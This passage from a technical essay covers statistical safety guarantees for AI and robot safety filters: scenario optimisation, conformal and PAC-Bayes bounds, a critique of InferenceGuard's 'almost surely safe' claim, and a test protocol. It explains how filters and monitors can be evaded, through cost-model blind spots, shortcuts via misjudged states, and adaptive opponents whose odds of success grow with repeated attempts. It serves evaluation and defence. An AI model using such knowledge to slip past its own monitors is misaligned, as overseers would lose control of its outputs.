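Scenario optimisation extends the calculation to tests in which some trials fail. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, applied it to safe sets learned by DeepReach. They draw N random states from the set that the network classifies as safe, run the learned fallback from each one and count the failures, k. They then choose ε so that

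Σ (from i = 0 to k) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer if a share ε of the states were unsafe. With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share is therefore at most ε.

In a problem with three vehicles that must not collide, Lin and Bansal found 731 failures in 3,684,118 runs. From this they could say with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set was safe. With an earlier version of their method, they could certify only regions in which no run had failed. Lowering the share of a region required to be safe from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the region they could certify by 45%.

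Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction, the method that set AnySafe's threshold, leads to the same bound. Conformal prediction's usual guarantee is an average over many possible test sets. After 300 trials without a failure, the average failure rate is 1 in 301, or 0.33%. The 0.99% figure is higher because it also allows for the chance that the trials happened to be easy.

PAC-Bayes theory deals with a further problem, which is that developers often use the trials to choose the policy. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) trains a robot in two phases. The first phase produces a spread of candidate policies, called the prior. The second uses fresh environments to shift weight towards candidates that do well, while keeping a bound on the expected cost in new environments low. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) uses the same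 theory for policies that have to work in unfamiliar environments. For costs between 0 and 1, a common form of the bound is

expected cost ≤ average cost in the trials + √( (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N ),

where KL measures how far the weights have moved from the prior and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 300 environments, no observed cost, no movement and δ = 5%, the bound is about 10%. Sharper forms bring it down to about 2%, still twice the bound from plain trials.

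The plain calculation does not account for picking the best of several versions. Suppose a team runs 300 trials on each of 20 versions of a filter, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and publishes the best version's result. The chance that at least one version has no failures is 63%. A valid test of the chosen version needs 300 new trials.

Sampling can also replace the assumption that the world model is exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of possible transition probabilities instead of single estimates. Its filter, called a shield, permits exactly those policies that are safe for every probability in the sets. When the sets are learned from samples, the shield is safe with high confidence, and performance with the shield in place recovers as the number of samples grows.

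### When the numbers stop applying

These bounds assume that the trials come from the same distribution as later use. Suppose a chatbot's filter fails in 10% of conversations with people in acute distress and in no others. If such conversations make up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is 0.1%, and 300 trials have a 74% chance of showing no failure. If their share later rises to 20%, the same filter will fail in 2% of all conversations, twice the published bound.

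Changing the model has a similar effect, because the theorem covers any task policy but trials cover only the one tested. Lin and Bansal avoid depending on the task policy by drawing states at random, so their percentage describes a share of the states rather than how often a system visits them. If a shortcut leads through the 0.02% of states that the network misjudges, a task policy that learns with the filter in place may take it on every run.

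The trials must also be independent. Three hundred messages from ten conversations are closer to ten trials than to 300, and so are 300 rewordings of ten requests. Bajcsy and Fisac also mention versions of conformal prediction for adversarial or changing data. Such methods typically adjust the threshold as errors come in, so somebody has to notice the errors, which is feasible for a braking system but much harder for financial advice.

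Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for systems such as robot vacuum cleaners, where sufficiently rare failures may be acceptable. They are more sceptical about driving, where a car can fail every time in some rare situation and still count as statistically safe because that situation hardly appears in the data. A worst-case guarantee would cover the situation if it lay within the stated assumptions.

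### What "almost surely safe" refers to

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest safety claims for a language model. It describes its method, InferenceGuard, as guaranteeing safe answers "almost surely", which in mathematics means with probability one.

The method gives each answer a safety budget, set to 10 in the tests. A learned cost model scores the growing text for harmfulness, and these costs use up the budget. Ji and colleagues add the remaining budget to the state and impose an infinite penalty once it runs out. They prove that if the best policy has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability one, because any positive probability of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite.

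The probability-one guarantee therefore concerns the learned cost, and it would hold even if the output were a death threat that the cost model scored as harmless. It also applies only to an exactly optimal policy, and only if some policy can always stay within the budget.

The working system departs from the theorem in several ways:

- The penalty is finite. If it were 1,000, a policy that overspent in one answer out of 1,000 would add only 1 to its expected cost, and a large enough gain in helpfulness could make that worthwhile. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal values approach those for an infinite penalty as the penalty grows.
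- A search takes the place of the optimal policy. In the main tests, it generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter and repeats. If none looks safe, it tries again with different tokens. After the last attempt it continues with whatever candidates it has, so it lacks a fallback.
- The theory assumes that costs are never negative, yet the reported average costs often are. If negative costs count towards the budget, harmless text can earn credit for harmful text. An opening that scores −5 followed by a passage that scores +14 would total 9 and stay within the budget.
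- The theory assumes that the latent state preserves every cost and every transition exactly, which no test in the paper establishes.

On safety-test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, InferenceGuard raised the share of answers within the budget, by its own measure, from 29.5% to 91.0% for Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. For Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, the share rose from 75.9% to 100%. If each of the 3,400 test samples counted once, the 100% result implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.09% of answers to similar prompts would exceed the budget.

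The same cost model trained the part that predicts when an answer will exceed the limit, guided the search and scored the results, a weakness that BRT-Align's tests share. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work, so their results don't show what happens when users look for texts that the cost model scores wrongly. The experiment is good evidence that search can keep a learned score within a limit, but each answer took 39 to 71 seconds instead of just over one.

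### Why a filter that stops everything looks safe

On Beaver-7B-v3, one version of ARGS is nearly as safe by this measure but almost useless. ARGS chooses each token with the help of a scoring model, and in this version Ji and colleagues used the cost model.

| Method | Answers within the budget | Average reward for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| ARGS with the cost model | 98.4% | 0.01 |
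| Best of 200 answers, with budget tracking | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 100% | 10.27 |

ARGS scores better on safety alone than choosing the best of 200 answers. Ji and colleagues explain that most of its answers are very short, so they don't use up the budget. A filter that halts every run is a more extreme case. If halting is safe, this filter is certain to pass the 300-trial test, and the resulting 1% bound is valid.

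Testers therefore need to count the safe successes, failures and unfinished runs in each set of runs. They should also run the same task policy from the same starting points without the filter. The comparison shows whether the failures the filter prevented became safe successes or unfinished runs.

### Measuring the filter's mistakes

A missed failure is an action that the monitor approves even though the fallback can't avoid failure afterwards. A false alarm is an action that the monitor rejects even though the fallback would have worked afterwards. Designers have to count them separately because moving the monitor's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

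Counting false alarms requires a simulator or a repeatable experiment, since in normal use nobody sees what a rejected action would have done. The tester restores the state in which the action was rejected, lets the action through, hands control to the fallback at once and records whether the fallback avoids failure. Applying the same procedure to approved actions finds the missed failures. If the task policy stayed in control, the test would measure that policy's safety rather than the filter's errors. A weak fallback can make a filter restrictive without causing any false alarms by this definition, so the test is worth repeating with the best fallback available.

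A high intervention rate can come from an unsafe task policy or an overcautious filter, so the rate is hard to interpret alone. Testing the filter with a task policy known to be safe separates the two causes, because any interventions are then probably unnecessary.

Warning time should be measured from the alarm to the last moment when the fallback still works, not to the failure itself. In the braking example, suppose a monitor raises its first alarm 45 m from the queue. The car needs 56.25 m to stop and was that far from the queue 0.375 seconds before the alarm, so the warning time is −0.375 seconds. Measuring to the collision at constant speed would give 1.5 seconds, even though the alarm came too late for the car to stop.

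Recovery requires that the fallback avoid the failure and that the task policy can then finish without triggering the same intervention again. If a web agent proposes the same forbidden payment ten times and the filter blocks it each time, the filter has prevented harm but the task remains unfinished.

### An order for the tests

The tests should begin with the parts, because a fault in one of them can make the results for the whole filter meaningless.

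1. Choose a judge that had no role in training, such as human readers, a different classifier or a measured outcome. Compare its verdicts with the filter's margin, and include cases that the filter approved.
2. Check predictions against new recordings. Measure the world model's error and count how often people did something outside the predictive action bound.
3. Run the fallback from states that the monitor approves, especially those with scores just above zero.
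4. Test the complete filter with the usual task policy, and record outcomes, both kinds of mistake, interventions, warning time and recovery.
5. Replace the task policy with a stronger one that played no part in training the filter.
6. Let an opponent attack the filter, with knowledge of how it works and the chance to learn from each attempt.
7. Fix the design, run fresh independent trials once and calculate the bound. Repeat this after any change to the model, the filter or the users.

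The stronger task policy tests the theorem's guarantee of safety for every task policy. It should be trained on the task behind the filter, which gives it an incentive to find actions that the monitor wrongly approves. Bajcsy and Fisac expect the assurances to grow stronger as AI models improve, since a filter can use the better models too. This is plausible if developers rebuild the filter with each generation of models. If they upgrade only the task policy, the old filter must evaluate plans that its world model may not represent.

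Tests against an adaptive opponent should report the success rate for a given number of attempts, because a per-message rate doesn't show how quickly the risk accumulates. Suppose a filter has passed 300 trials without a failure and its true failure rate is 1%, about the highest rate consistent with that result. If each new attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An opponent who learns from the rejections will probably need fewer attempts.
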